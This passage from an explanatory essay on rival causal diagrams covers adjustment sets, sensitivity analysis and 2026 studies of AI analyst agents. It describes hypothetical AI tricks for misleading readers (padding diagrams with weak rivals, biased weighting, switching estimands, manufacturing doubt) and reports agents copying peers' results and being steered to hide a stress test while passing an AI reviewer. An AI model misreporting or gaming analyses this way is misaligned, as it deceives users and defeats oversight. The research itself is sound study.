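Extra diagrams are easy to produce, so a report that nine out of ten diagrams support a conclusion is weaker evidence than many readers will think. For example, the list {0.30, 0, 0} makes zero look twice as likely as 0.30, although the survey data don't support either value over the other.

Suppose the survey also asks how much coffee people drink, and coffee is related to exercise and mood only through sleep. Four diagrams then fit equally well, one for each variable that could come first. Exercise affects mood only in the diagram where exercise comes first, so the list becomes {0.30, 0, 0, 0}. With ten variables like coffee, 12 of the 13 diagrams would give an effect of zero, even though the new variables provide no evidence about exercise and mood.

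Okubo's stopping rule removes these copies, because the diagrams that yield zero all permit the same specifications once we ignore the irrelevant variables. Near-copies are harder to remove. Two of his union diagrams differ only on whether to allow adjustment for marriage, and they give 0.103 and 0.105. They count as two diagrams because they permit different specifications, but a reader learns almost nothing from the second.

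Software can add near-copies by accident. *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020) found that the faster version of IDA often returns more distinct estimates than there are possible effects. Two adjustment sets can be valid for the same effect but give slightly different estimates in a finite sample, so one effect looks like two. Grouping diagrams by their results rather than by how they are drawn solves most of this problem.

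Grouping doesn't help if the set is padded with weak rivals. An AI could represent the experts' position with a diagram that includes one implausible arrow, so that readers reject the whole position. The set would then include the experts' conclusion but not their reasons. As a safeguard, Okubo suggests letting someone who holds the opposing view draw that diagram. Readers who know nothing about the field would still have to trust that this person drew it competently.

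### Choosing the weights

An AI can include every important diagram and still get the answer it wants by choosing how much weight to give each one. In the energy example, giving weight w to the mediator diagram and the rest to the confounder diagram produces an average of

0.30w − 0.28(1 − w)

This is zero when w is about 0.48. With a weight of 0.55 on the mediator diagram, exercise appears to improve mood slightly (0.04), and with a weight of 0.45 it appears to worsen mood slightly (−0.02). Few people could explain why one of these weights is more reasonable than the other.

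Weights can also conceal the disagreement. The structural share usually falls towards zero as one diagram's weight approaches 100%, however far apart the diagrams' answers are. Okubo therefore calculates the share for a wide range of weights. In the survey of 595 workers, it stays between 90% and 96% as long as each diagram gets at least 5% of the weight. In the survey of 534 workers, it ranges from 61% to 91%.

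Readers may find it more useful to know the weight at which the conclusion changes. An honest report could say that exercise improves mood on average only if the mediator diagram has at least a 48% chance of being right, assuming that one of the two diagrams is correct. Readers can then decide whether that seems likely. But an AI can also weight its diagrams without numbers, by calling one "the standard account" and another "a theoretical possibility", or by writing three paragraphs about the first and half a sentence about the second.

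### Changing the question between diagrams

Rival diagrams should give competing answers to a single question. If the question changes from one diagram to the next, an AI can make the conclusions appear to agree when they don't, or hide real agreement.

For example, an AI could make exercise appear to do nothing for mood by presenting both the mediator diagram and the confounder diagram and reporting zero for each. Under the confounder diagram, zero is the total effect. Under the mediator diagram, zero is only the part of the effect that doesn't run through sleep, and the total effect is 0.30. Each zero is correct for the effect it measures, and the report appears to pass the check.

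An AI can also change which people the estimate describes. In an example adapted from Okubo, half the population gains nothing from a training course and the other half gains one point. Only 20% of the first group take the course, compared with 80% of the second. The average effect is 0.5 across the whole population but 0.8 among the people who took the course, because four out of five of them belong to the group that benefits. Reporting 0.5 under one diagram and 0.8 under another would suggest a causal dispute where none exists.

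Changing the outcome scale causes the same problem. In the hurricane study, Okubo modeled the average number of deaths with one type of regression and the average logarithm of deaths with another. The structural share was 11.3% in the first and 5.2% in the second, but it fell to 1.9% when he pooled them, as an earlier study had done. He reports the pooled figure only for comparison, because the two regressions estimate different quantities.

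To prevent this, the analyst should state the estimand once, before presenting any diagrams, and check that every number refers to the same effect, population and scale. Changing the estimand between diagrams is one of the easier tricks for a reader or a second model to catch. Stating the estimand first doesn't stop an AI from choosing a convenient one, such as the effect of exercise on mood among people whose sleep stays the same.

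### Making a sound finding look fragile

An AI that disputes an expert consensus may only need to persuade readers that nobody knows the answer, not that its own claim is right. To create that doubt, it can add diagrams instead of removing them.

One of Okubo's examples shows how much a single poor diagram can affect the results. He estimated how much an American job-training programme raised participants' earnings, using data on 185 trainees and 15,992 people from a national survey. In two of his diagrams, earnings before the programme affected whether people joined it. One required adjusting for earnings in 1975 and the other for earnings in both 1974 and 1975. They gave average gains of $967 and $1,003, and every specification they allowed put the gain above $550.

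In a third diagram, only characteristics such as age and education affected who joined the programme, so analysts could leave out past earnings. Okubo knew of no account of how people entered the programme that would support this diagram, and he included it only as a stress test. Its estimates ranged from a loss of $3,528 to a gain of $1,264, with an average gain of about $345. Including this diagram raised the structural share from 0.8% to 13.2%. An AI could then truthfully report that the programme's estimated effect ranged from a large loss to a moderate gain across three causal diagrams.

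Okubo requires a reason for each disputed role, and he doesn't accept "someone might disagree" as one. Analysts must also label hypotheses as such, so a report can separate the diagrams that rest on them. These rules help, but a language model can write a plausible mechanism for almost any arrow in seconds, and a layperson will find it hard to tell a serious hypothesis from a frivolous one.

Accepting only published mechanisms would be too strict. It would have excluded the arrows from union coverage to occupation, which are only hypotheses, and hidden the most useful result of the comparison, the difference between a pay premium of 7% and one of 11%.

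### An earlier attempt in economics

Economists had a similar argument in the 1980s about a method meant to stop researchers from reporting only the regressions they liked. Leamer (1983), in *Take the Con Out of Econometrics*, divided the uncertainty in an estimate into sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows, and uncertainty about whether the model is right, which doesn't. Suppose the sampling part has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the model part 0.05. The total is √(0.0009 + 0.0025), or about 0.058. A hundred times as much data would reduce the sampling part to 0.003, but the total would still be about 0.050.

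Leamer's remedy was *extreme-bounds analysis*. The analyst decides which controls must be in every regression and which are doubtful. A computer then finds the lowest and highest estimates that any combination of the doubtful controls can produce. If these bounds lie on opposite sides of zero, the finding is fragile.

The result depends on how the analyst sorts the controls. In the energy example, if the analyst treats energy as doubtful, the bounds are −0.28 and 0.30, and the finding is fragile. If energy must be in every regression, the only estimate is −0.28, and exercise appears reliably bad for mood. If the analyst leaves energy out, exercise appears reliably good for mood.

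In their 1985 reply, *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, McAleer, Pagan and Volker argued that the method was arbitrary in exactly the same way as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. They also showed that the bounds depend only on a standard statistic that measures how much worse the regression fits without the doubtful controls, so in their view the method gave economists no new information. An analyst who puts a strong predictor of the outcome on the doubtful list can expect wide bounds, even if nobody seriously doubts that it belongs in the regression.

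Another objection to the method was that it made too many findings look fragile. Leamer and a colleague, McManus, applied it to whether the death penalty deters murder and concluded that the answer depended largely on what the researcher already believed. *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis* rejected this conclusion. It applied the same bounds to well-known economic models of demand, production and investment in human capital, and argued from the results that the method itself was at fault.

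Rival diagrams improve on extreme bounds because they show why the analyst doubts a control, so a critic can object to a particular arrow. In extreme bounds, "doubtful" can mean that a control might be a mediator, that it might be irrelevant, or only that the analyst would prefer to leave it out. But the analyst still decides which arrows to dispute, as Leamer's analyst decided which controls to doubt.

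More than twenty-five years later, the economists Angrist and Pischke returned to Leamer's complaint. They favoured better research designs, such as experiments and situations that resemble them, which make the answer depend less on the choice of controls.

### When is agreement among diagrams evidence?

Suppose an AI avoids all these tricks, and every diagram in a reasonable set gives a positive effect. Philosophers of science disagree about how much this should reassure us. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins argued that since every model of nature simplifies, scientists should build several that simplify in different ways. If the models all lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

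The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that agreement among models guarantees a result only if we know that one of the models is true. Otherwise, the models may agree because they share a false assumption, and adding more models that make the same assumption doesn't help.

Their objection applies directly to rival diagrams. IDA assumes that one diagram on its list is true, so its users can draw firm conclusions when all the effects have the same sign. A set of diagrams drawn from published disputes may not include a true one. In Okubo's simulation with a hidden confounder, for example, all four diagrams were wrong in the same way.

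More recently, the philosopher Jonah Schupbach argued that agreement among models becomes stronger evidence when an additional model can rule out some other explanation for the earlier agreement. On his view, adding more models, or models that look very different, doesn't by itself strengthen the evidence.

Suppose several diagrams agree either because the effect is real or because they all omit the same confounder, and we think the two explanations are equally likely. Another diagram that omits the confounder would give a positive result in either case, so the odds would stay at 50:50. Now suppose we can use data that largely remove the confounder's influence, and that these would show a positive effect with probability 0.9 if the effect is real and 0.2 if it isn't. A positive result would raise the probability that the effect is real to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

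By this standard, the six union diagrams provide less support than their number suggests. They address objections about occupation, industry and marriage, but not the objection about unmeasured differences between workers. Adding another diagram that gives marriage a different role would not address that objection either. Cornwell and Rupert's much lower estimate, which comes from following the same workers over time, addresses part of it, though the estimate isn't directly comparable with the others.

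## What evidence can rule out a rival diagram?

Readers who learn that a union contract raised pay by 11% under one diagram and by 7% under another know what the dispute is about, but not which estimate is right. If no evidence could rule out a diagram, readers would probably pick whichever answer they already liked, and an AI arguing against a consensus could always cite a diagram that supported its case. Running more specifications won't settle the dispute, so other evidence is needed.

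### Testing what a diagram implies

The diagram in which exercise improves mood only through sleep implies that exercise and mood are unrelated among people who sleep equally well, and in the invented survey they were unrelated. If the correlation between exercise and mood had been 0.45 instead of 0.30, the slope of mood on exercise, holding sleep fixed, would have been (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.75 = 0.20. A large survey with that result would have ruled out this diagram and the other two that imply the same thing.

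An analyst could rescue the diagram by adding an arrow from exercise to mood. Every pair of variables would then be linked, and the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains that such a diagram implies nothing testable without further restrictions. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), the manual for a program that lists what a diagram implies, notes that diagrams with fewer arrows are generally easier to refute. An AI that fills its diagram with arrows can truthfully report that no data contradict it, but that is not evidence that the diagram is right.

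Larger diagrams can imply dozens of independences, and real data usually contradict some of them. A hidden confounder may be the cause, but the tests also raise false alarms at a rate that is unknown in practice. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, therefore compare the diagram with random ones. They keep the layout of the arrows, shuffle the names of the variables many times, and count how many implied independences the data contradict each time. If more than 5% of the shuffled diagrams do at least as well as the original, they consider the original refuted, provided that its implications are distinctive enough to test. They report that many diagrams drawn by experts or found by algorithms fail to beat the random ones.

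The exercise diagram isn't distinctive enough for this test. Two of the six ways to arrange its three variable names put sleep in the middle and so imply the same independence as the original. Even with perfect data, a third of the shuffled diagrams would do as well as the original. Larger diagrams are easier to test, but one that fits the data better than nearly all its shuffled versions may still be wrong about the single arrow in dispute. No test of this kind can distinguish between rivals that are Markov equivalent.

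Rare events may provide another kind of test. A sudden shock to one variable should show up in its effects but not in its causes, so extreme observations can help show which way an arrow points. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) develops tests of whether a given diagram is the true one, based on how unusual each value is given the values of its causes. A simpler version uses how unusual each value is by itself, but its guarantee against false alarms holds only for diagrams with at most one path between any two variables, which excludes most of the diagrams in this kind of dispute.

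### What dates can settle

An effect can't come before its cause, so dates are often the easiest way to rule out a diagram. But a variable such as occupation can be a confounder for this year's treatment and a mediator for last year's. Okubo points out that an analyst with several years of data therefore has to draw such a variable once for each year.

Ghosh and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Which Covariates to Adjust for?*, describe a case where the dates of measurement can't rule out either diagram. They use data on 9,915 American households to estimate how much wealthier people become when an employer offers a 401(k), a type of retirement savings plan. Some economists argue that workers choose jobs mainly for the income, which would make income a confounder. But keen savers may choose an employer because it offers a plan, and their income would then partly result from that choice. The survey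 recorded income and plan access in the same round of interviews, so it can't show which came first.

Even a variable that clearly came before the treatment may not be a confounder. Suppose family wealth makes people more likely to take a training course, ability raises later pay, and both raise school grades. Grades come before the course, but they are a collider. Among people with the same grades, those from wealthy families tend to have less ability, so adjusting for grades makes the course look worse than it is.

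Ghosh and Rothenhäusler simulated a structure like this, with a true effect of 1. In one dataset of 1,000 people, the 95% confidence interval was 0.90 to 2.02 without adjusting for the collider and −1.30 to −0.50 after adjusting for it. When they repeated the simulation 1,000 times, none of the adjusted intervals contained the true effect. So if an AI defends a control by saying "we measured it before the treatment", it has ruled out that the control is a mediator, but the control could still be a collider.

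### Looking for an effect that can't exist

A *negative control* is an outcome that the treatment can't affect but that the suspected confounder can. If the treatment appears to affect it, something else must be producing the association.

Studies of older people had found that those who got a flu vaccine were much less likely to die during the winter. Jackson and colleagues (2006) checked the months before the flu season, when the vaccine could hardly have saved anyone. Vaccinated people had 0.56 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people during the season, but only 0.39 times the risk before it. The vaccinated people must have been healthier to begin with, so any diagram that left out this difference was wrong.

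A negative control that shows no association is less informative, because it may not share the confounder that matters. Accidental deaths, for example, might show that one group is more cautious than another, but probably not that it has a lower inherited risk of heart disease. An AI could choose an outcome that isn't affected by the confounder its critics propose, find no association, and present this as evidence that the confounder doesn't exist. The critics should therefore have a say in choosing the control.

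### Comparing the estimates with an experiment

Okubo's job-training data come from a programme that assigned people to training at random. In that experiment, training raised yearly earnings by an estimated $1,794 (standard error $633, 95% confidence interval about $554 to $3,035). For his own estimates, Okubo drew the comparison group from a national survey instead, so he could check which diagrams gave estimates close to the experimental result.

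| Specifications | Average estimate from regression | Average estimate for people like the trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, without 1975 earnings | −$900 | Also far below the experiment |
| Diagram that requires 1975 earnings | $967 | $1,331 |
| Diagram that requires 1974 and 1975 earnings | $1,003 | $1,405 |

Across all 256 combinations of the eight controls, the regression estimates averaged −$1,153 and only 50.8% were positive. Someone who looked only at these estimates would conclude that the data provide almost no evidence about the effect of training.

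The estimates in the first row come from 12 specifications that only the demographics-only diagram allows. All 12 lie below the experiment's confidence interval, so they are inconsistent with the experiment's result. Every regression estimate allowed by the other two diagrams lies inside the interval.

There was evidence against the demographics-only diagram even without the experiment. The diagram implies that, among people with the same age, education and other demographics, those who joined the programme had earned no less in the past than those who didn't. If so, adjusting for 1975 earnings should have made little difference to the estimate. Instead, the adjustment changed the estimate from an average loss of $900 to a gain of more than $900.

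The regression averages for the two remaining diagrams are still about $800 below the experimental result. Part of the gap may arise because a regression doesn't necessarily average over the same people as the experiment. So Okubo also used an estimator that averages over the people who took the training, which gave the figures in the last column and roughly halved the gap. When he measured the uncertainty with a smaller set of specifications, the remaining gap was about $500 to $600 and could have been due to chance.

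The experiment doesn't show which of these two diagrams is right, since their estimates differ by only about $73, and both could be wrong. A hidden confounder that shifts the estimates by a few hundred dollars could easily go unnoticed with a standard error this large. Okubo notes that differences between the two populations, or between the forms of the models, could also explain the remaining gap.

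A reader who has a good experiment may not need the diagrams. The comparison is most useful for the next training programme, which may have no experiment, because it shows that an analysis that omits past earnings can be badly wrong.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher accepted that smokers got more lung cancer but disputed the reason. He proposed that some people's genes made them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. His main evidence was that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins. His diagram was smoking ← genes → cancer, and nobody could test it with an experiment that made people smoke for decades.

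Cornfield and colleagues (1959) replied by working out how strong Fisher's hidden cause would have to be. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Suppose smoking is harmless and a hidden trait multiplies the risk by R. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the trait, then the ratio of their risks is

(1 + p₁(R − 1)) / (1 + p₀(R − 1))

This can't exceed p₁ / p₀, however large R is, so the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers had it, at least 45% of smokers would have to have it too. By the same formula, the trait must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine, and nobody knew of a trait that met both conditions.

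This kind of calculation is a *sensitivity analysis*. VanderWeele and Ding (2017) condensed it into one number, the *E-value*: the smallest risk ratio that a hidden cause would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome, beyond the measured controls, to explain away the whole association. If both risk ratios equal E, the hidden cause can produce an apparent risk ratio of at most E² / (2E − 1). Setting this equal to the observed risk ratio, RR, and solving for E gives

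E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For smoking, E = 9 + √(9 × 8), or about 17.5. The hidden cause would need risk ratios of about 17.5 with both smoking and lung cancer. If one were weaker than that, the other would have to be stronger.

Fisher's proposed arrows from genes to both smoking and lung cancer do exist. In 2008 geneticists found variants on chromosome 15 associated with heavier smoking and with lung cancer, but each copy raises the odds of cancer by only about 30%, which is too little to produce the ninefold difference between smokers and nonsmokers. Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, too fast for a change in people's genes to explain. Hjelmborg and colleagues (2017) compared identical twins of whom only one had smoked and found that the smokers had about five times the lung cancer risk of their twins.

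The E-value is designed for risks. For linear regressions, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) proposed the *robustness value*, which is the share of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome that a hidden cause would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. "Remaining" means left over after adjusting for the measured controls. The formula is

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

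Here f² is the squared ratio of the estimate to its standard error, divided by the degrees of freedom (the number of people minus the number of coefficients in the regression).

We can roughly calculate the robustness value for the survey of 595 workers. If occupation came before union coverage, the estimate is 0.103 and the standard error is about 0.028. With about 585 degrees of freedom, f² is 0.023 and the robustness value is about 14%. If occupation resulted from union coverage, the estimate is 0.071, the standard error is 0.026 and the robustness value is about 11%. An unmeasured difference in skill that explained 14% of the remaining variation in both union coverage and pay would be enough to eliminate the effect under either diagram.

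Ghosh and Rothenhäusler note that sensitivity analyses start from one adjustment set and assess how wrong it could be. An AI that reports several diagrams should therefore report a separate sensitivity value for each. These values also apply to a confounder that every diagram omits, but they don't show whether one exists. Readers still have to judge whether a confounder of the reported strength is plausible, which is much easier for a risk ratio of 17.5 than for one of 2 or 3.

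### Hormones and heart disease

Before 2002, many doctors believed that hormone therapy protected women from heart disease after menopause. In a 1991 review of the observational studies, Stampfer and Colditz found that women who took oestrogen had 0.56 times the risk of heart disease of women who didn't. To calculate an E-value for a protective effect, we first invert the risk ratio. Here 1 / 0.56 is about 1.79, so E = 1.79 + √(1.79 × 0.79), or about 3. A hidden cause much weaker than Fisher's could therefore explain the finding away.

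The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, then assigned 16,608 women at random to a combination of oestrogen and progestin or to a placebo. In 2002 its researchers stopped this part of the trial early and reported that the women taking hormones had 29% more heart disease. A second trial, of oestrogen alone, later found no clear effect on heart disease.

One explanation is that healthier and wealthier women were more likely to take hormones. In the 1980s Petitti and colleagues had already found a sign of this using a negative control. Hormone users were also less likely to die from accidents, suicide or homicide, which hormones were unlikely to prevent.

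Another explanation is that many of the studies compared women already taking hormones with women who had never taken them, so they tended to miss women who had a heart attack soon after starting. Most of the apparent protection disappeared when Hernán and colleagues (2008) reanalysed existing data from a large study of American nurses, comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who hadn't, as a trial would. The starters had an estimated 42% higher risk in the first two years, though with a wide margin of error, and about the same risk over the whole follow-up.

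The women in the trial also differed from those in the earlier studies. They were 63 on average, while most women who take hormones start around menopause. When Rossouw and colleagues (2007) combined the two trials, they estimated that hormones lowered the risk of heart disease by 24% in women less than ten years past menopause and raised it by 28% in women at least twenty years past it. The first figure could be due to chance, so the trials neither show nor rule out that hormones protect younger women.

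Fisher's diagram and the diagram in which healthier women choose hormones have the same shape, with a hidden cause of both treatment and outcome. An AI could have drawn either one to dispute what most experts believed, and a layperson would have found both plausible. To explain the association, the hidden cause had to be very strong in the smoking case but only moderately strong in the hormone case, and the other evidence pointed in opposite directions in the two cases.

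### Drawing a conclusion when only one candidate has to be right

Sometimes the evidence can't narrow the candidate diagrams to one. Statisticians have recently developed methods that still give a single result, on the assumption that at least one candidate is right, even if the analyst doesn't know which. This assumption would fail if, for example, every candidate omitted the same confounder.

*Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests*, by Yang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, presents a way to test whether a treatment has no average effect, using estimates from several models. If the treatment has no average effect and at least one model is right, that model's estimate should be close to zero, and so should the product of all the estimates. The method tests whether the product differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

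They applied it to smoking and blood sugar in 3,477 people. One model adjusted for measured confounders, and a second assumed that smoking affects blood sugar only through high blood pressure. Neither showed a significant effect. A third used earlier high blood pressure as an *instrument*, a variable assumed to affect blood sugar only by changing whether people smoke. Its results suggested that smoking greatly reduces blood sugar, with a p-value below one in a billion. The combined p-value was 0.68, so an AI couldn't use the third model alone to claim a significant effect.

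In another example, three models each gave a p-value below 0.01 for the effect of attending a Catholic high school on men's later income. The combined p-value was 0.095, partly because the three estimates were correlated and so provided less evidence together than they seemed to.

The test doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and it can miss a real effect. If a wrong model gives an estimate of zero, the product of the estimates is zero, whatever the right model's estimate is. An AI that wanted to report "no significant effect" could exploit this by adding a bad model with an estimate near zero.

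Bhattacharya, Ocelli and Westling (2026), in *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty*, do estimate the size. They give each model a score, β, that measures how far the data depart from something the model implies, and weight the models in proportion to

e^(−(β/a)²)

where a controls how severely the method penalises a departure. Suppose a is 0.1, one model is right and has a score of zero, and two wrong models each have a score of 0.2. The weights are then in the ratio 1 : 0.018 : 0.018, so the wrong models together get about 3.5% of the weight. The bias in the combined estimate is at most 3.5% of the larger of their two biases.

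This method requires at least one model to be both right and testable. It also requires further assumptions, usually including the order in which some of the variables occurred. It does not help with the exercise survey, because the mediator and confounder diagrams are Markov equivalent.

Ghosh and Rothenhäusler's method doesn't need a testable model, but it changes the population to which the estimate applies. Suppose one adjustment set gives an effect of 1 for younger households and 3 for older ones, while another gives 2 and 1. If half the households are young, the two averages are 2 and 1.5. If two-thirds are young, both averages are 1.67, which is the true average effect in that population if either set is valid. Among the populations where all the candidate sets give the same average effect, the method finds the one closest to the original. It changes only the mix of characteristics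 that every adjustment set includes.

There may be no population in which the sets give the same effect. If one set gives a higher estimate than another for every kind of household, no mix of households will make the two estimates agree. The method also can't be used if the sets have no variable in common.

With four adjustment sets for the retirement-plan data, the method gave a confidence interval about 77% narrower than the range covering all four separate intervals. The new population resembled the original in income and education but was younger, so the result is less informative for households close to retirement.

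## Do AI analysts make different assumptions, and can they be steered?

So far, the AI that picks a convenient causal diagram has been hypothetical. In 2026, researchers gave real datasets to large numbers of AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs its own code, and recorded the agents' choices. If agents with the same task make different choices, a user can run several and keep the result that suits them. The user may also be able to push an agent towards a result by wording the request a certain way. The researchers tested both possibilities, though mostly with choices that have little to do with causal diagrams.

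### One market and 150 agents

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and asked each to test six hypotheses, each about how much one feature of the market had changed per year. The data covered every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. All the agents used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with 100 running on the Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 on Opus 4.6. They worked in isolation because some agents in trial runs had found other agents' results and copied them.

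The interquartile range in this table is the width of the range that contains the middle half of the estimates:

| Feature of the market | Median estimate (% a year) | Interquartile range | Choice that explained most variation | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (how unpredictable prices are) | −0.06 | 2.43 | Whether to ignore the sign of a correlation | 17% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
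| Realised spread (what dealers earn on a trade) | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight the trades | 14% |
| Volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure of impact | 62% |

Agents that measured volume in dollars found a median rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose over the decade, so each share traded was worth more. Among agents that made the same choice, the interquartile range was at most 0.25.

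The two Claude models measured efficiency differently. Of the Sonnet agents, 87% used the correlation between successive price changes, while all the Opus agents used a ratio that compares price variation over longer and shorter periods. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents on Codex, a similar tool from OpenAI, and 34 of them measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The interquartile range for volume was 10.7 among the Claude agents and 1.7 among the Codex agents. Someone who ran only Codex would have seen close agreement and might never have noticed that volume could be measured another way.

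The agents also explored fewer approaches than people do. All 150 fitted a trend line by ordinary regression. In the study of human finance researchers that Gao and Xiao were imitating, 58% of the teams calculated relative changes instead, and no agent did. The instructions may partly explain this, since they asked for an average change per year. But a candidate set of diagrams drawn up by a single model could have a similar gap, and running the model more often wouldn't fill it.

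The experiment cost $1,558 for 450 runs, or about $3.50 a run, with each agent working in three rounds. At that price, selective reporting is cheap. If one run in ten happens to support a claim, the chance that at least one of 20 independent runs supports it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and 20 runs would cost about $70.

### Agreement by imitation

In the second round, the agents received written reviews from other AI agents, then revised their work. Although 42% of them changed their measure, the interquartile ranges hardly moved. For volume, 41% of the agents moved towards the median estimate and 40% moved away from it.

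In the third round, each agent saw the five highest-rated reports. The interquartile range then fell by 80% to 99% among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, but across all agents it fell for some hypotheses and rose for others. To measure efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used correlations switched to the ratio that the top reports used.

The changes for volume suggest that the agents were copying rather than reasoning. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the agents that switched should have moved in the same direction. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents had agreed on whom to copy, not on what was correct. Agreement between two AI systems is therefore weak evidence when one has read the other's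 answer first.

### Telling the analyst what to find

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested whether a user can steer the result, which bears more directly on cherry-picking. They gave agents three tasks:

- to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, with the data that 29 human teams had analysed
- to test whether AI tools make programmers slower, with data from a randomised experiment
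- to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely, with data from American election surveys

Bertran and colleagues tested AI agents using four language models and five versions of the instructions. The neutral version called for a rigorous analysis. Another added that the analyst expected the hypothesis to be false, and a third that the analyst was already convinced it was true. Every agent received an exact estimand, so differences in the results could not come from a vague question.

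A fourth version told the agent to search exhaustively for the most favourable specification it could defend and to present it as the main result. It described the task as a stress test and forbade inventing data. The fifth told the agent not to mention the stress test in its report and to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means.

A separate AI reviewer then read the full record of each analysis, including the code and intermediate results, and rejected the ones it considered invalid. It approved 3,303 of the 4,946 analyses, or 67%.

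| Instruction to the agent | Share of analyses the reviewer rejected |
|---|---|
| Expect the hypothesis to be false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Expect the hypothesis to be true | 22% |
| Search for the most favourable specification | 53% |
| Search for it by any means and hide the purpose | 57% |

Agents declared the hypothesis supported much more often under the last instruction than under the first. The difference was 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming experiment. These figures appear to include analyses that the reviewer rejected. The difference was smaller among the approved analyses but remained, and Bertran and colleagues plot it without giving a figure.

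An AI that sets out to support a hypothesis can sometimes do it in a way that another AI accepts, even when the second AI has the whole record of the first one's work. A layperson who sees only the finished argument is in a worse position to judge it. The agents' expectations alone made only a modest difference, so users who mention that they believe a hypothesis probably do much less damage than users who ask the AI to support it.

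Some analyses that the reviewer approved may still be unsound. The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models doing the analyses, and it did not reliably catch simple mistakes. In fewer than 1% of analyses, the agent confused the direction of the effect, for example by declaring the hypothesis supported when the estimate pointed the other way. Bertran and colleagues corrected these cases with a short program. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from bad analyses that the reviewer missed rather than from disagreement among good ones. All four models also date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to steer or better at hiding that they have been steered.

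The largest gap was in the programming experiment, where rival diagrams should matter least. The experiment randomized when programmers could use AI tools, so, as in the drought experiment, rival diagrams should agree on the total effect unless an analyst adjusts for something the tools affected. Most of the steering there must have come from other choices, such as how agents handled recorded times of zero, or from agents claiming more than their results justified. Reporting results under several diagrams would probably not have exposed that steering.

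Bertran and colleagues also gave agents less freedom by supplying the written specification of one human team from the football study, though the agents could deviate where they saw a reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's result. The choices the team had left unstated made little difference, at least for this specification.

### Which choices changed the verdict?

Researchers have to identify the choices made in the football task before they can tell which ones mattered, and a fixed checklist misses many. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the agents' choices into 21 types. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examined 204 of the football analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that a third of the 1,120 recorded choices fit none of these types.

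In their own method, a language model goes through each program, marks every line that carries out a choice, and groups choices that do the same thing. It treats two choices as alternatives if no competent analyst could make both in a single program. With the code of 19 human teams added, the method found 3,946 choices and grouped them under 317 questions. Only 17 of these questions came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and divided the analysts substantially.

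Balaji and colleagues recovered about 64% of the choices in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones from the reports' prose alone. When they compared the code with the prose line by line, they found that 7% to 9% of the choices appeared only in the code. An AI could therefore disclose its diagram and still leave out something that changed its answer, perhaps without any intent to deceive.

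Balaji and colleagues then estimated how much each choice contributed to the agent's verdict on whether the hypothesis was supported. Together, the choices they examined explained 49% of the variation in verdicts. The method of calculating standard errors contributed the most, at 11 percentage points. It doesn't change the estimated effect, but it affects whether the effect counts as statistically significant. The choice of adjustment set contributed only 2 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.407).

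Reporting conclusions under rival diagrams would therefore have addressed only a small part of the disagreement in this task. But this result comes from one model and one much-studied dataset, and controls can matter much more elsewhere, as they did in the union data.

Most of the choices in these experiments were of the kind that no diagram can settle:

| Task | Choices that don't depend on a causal diagram | Choices that do |
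|---|---|---|
| Market trends | Dollars or shares, logarithms or raw values, how to weight trades | None of the most influential ones |
| Red cards | Type of regression, standard errors, how to treat medium skin tones | Which controls to include |
| Programming experiment | How to treat times of zero, how to allow for differences between programmers | Which controls to include, although randomisation makes this less important |
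| Television news | Type of regression, standard errors, whether to combine survey years | Which controls to include |

Controlling for variables measured after treatment and selecting the sample after treatment are also causal choices. Both came up when Gao and Xiao had agents assess published studies, but neither was a main source of disagreement among their 150 market analysts, who were describing trends rather than estimating a treatment effect.

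### Asking for a significant result

Some AI agents refuse an open request to p-hack, that is, to try one analysis after another until a result is statistically significant. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a test of this by Asher and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, in which two coding agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The prompts put increasing pressure on the agents to find one. Their estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts and even when the user asked for significant results, which the agents refused to produce on the grounds that it was scientific misconduct.

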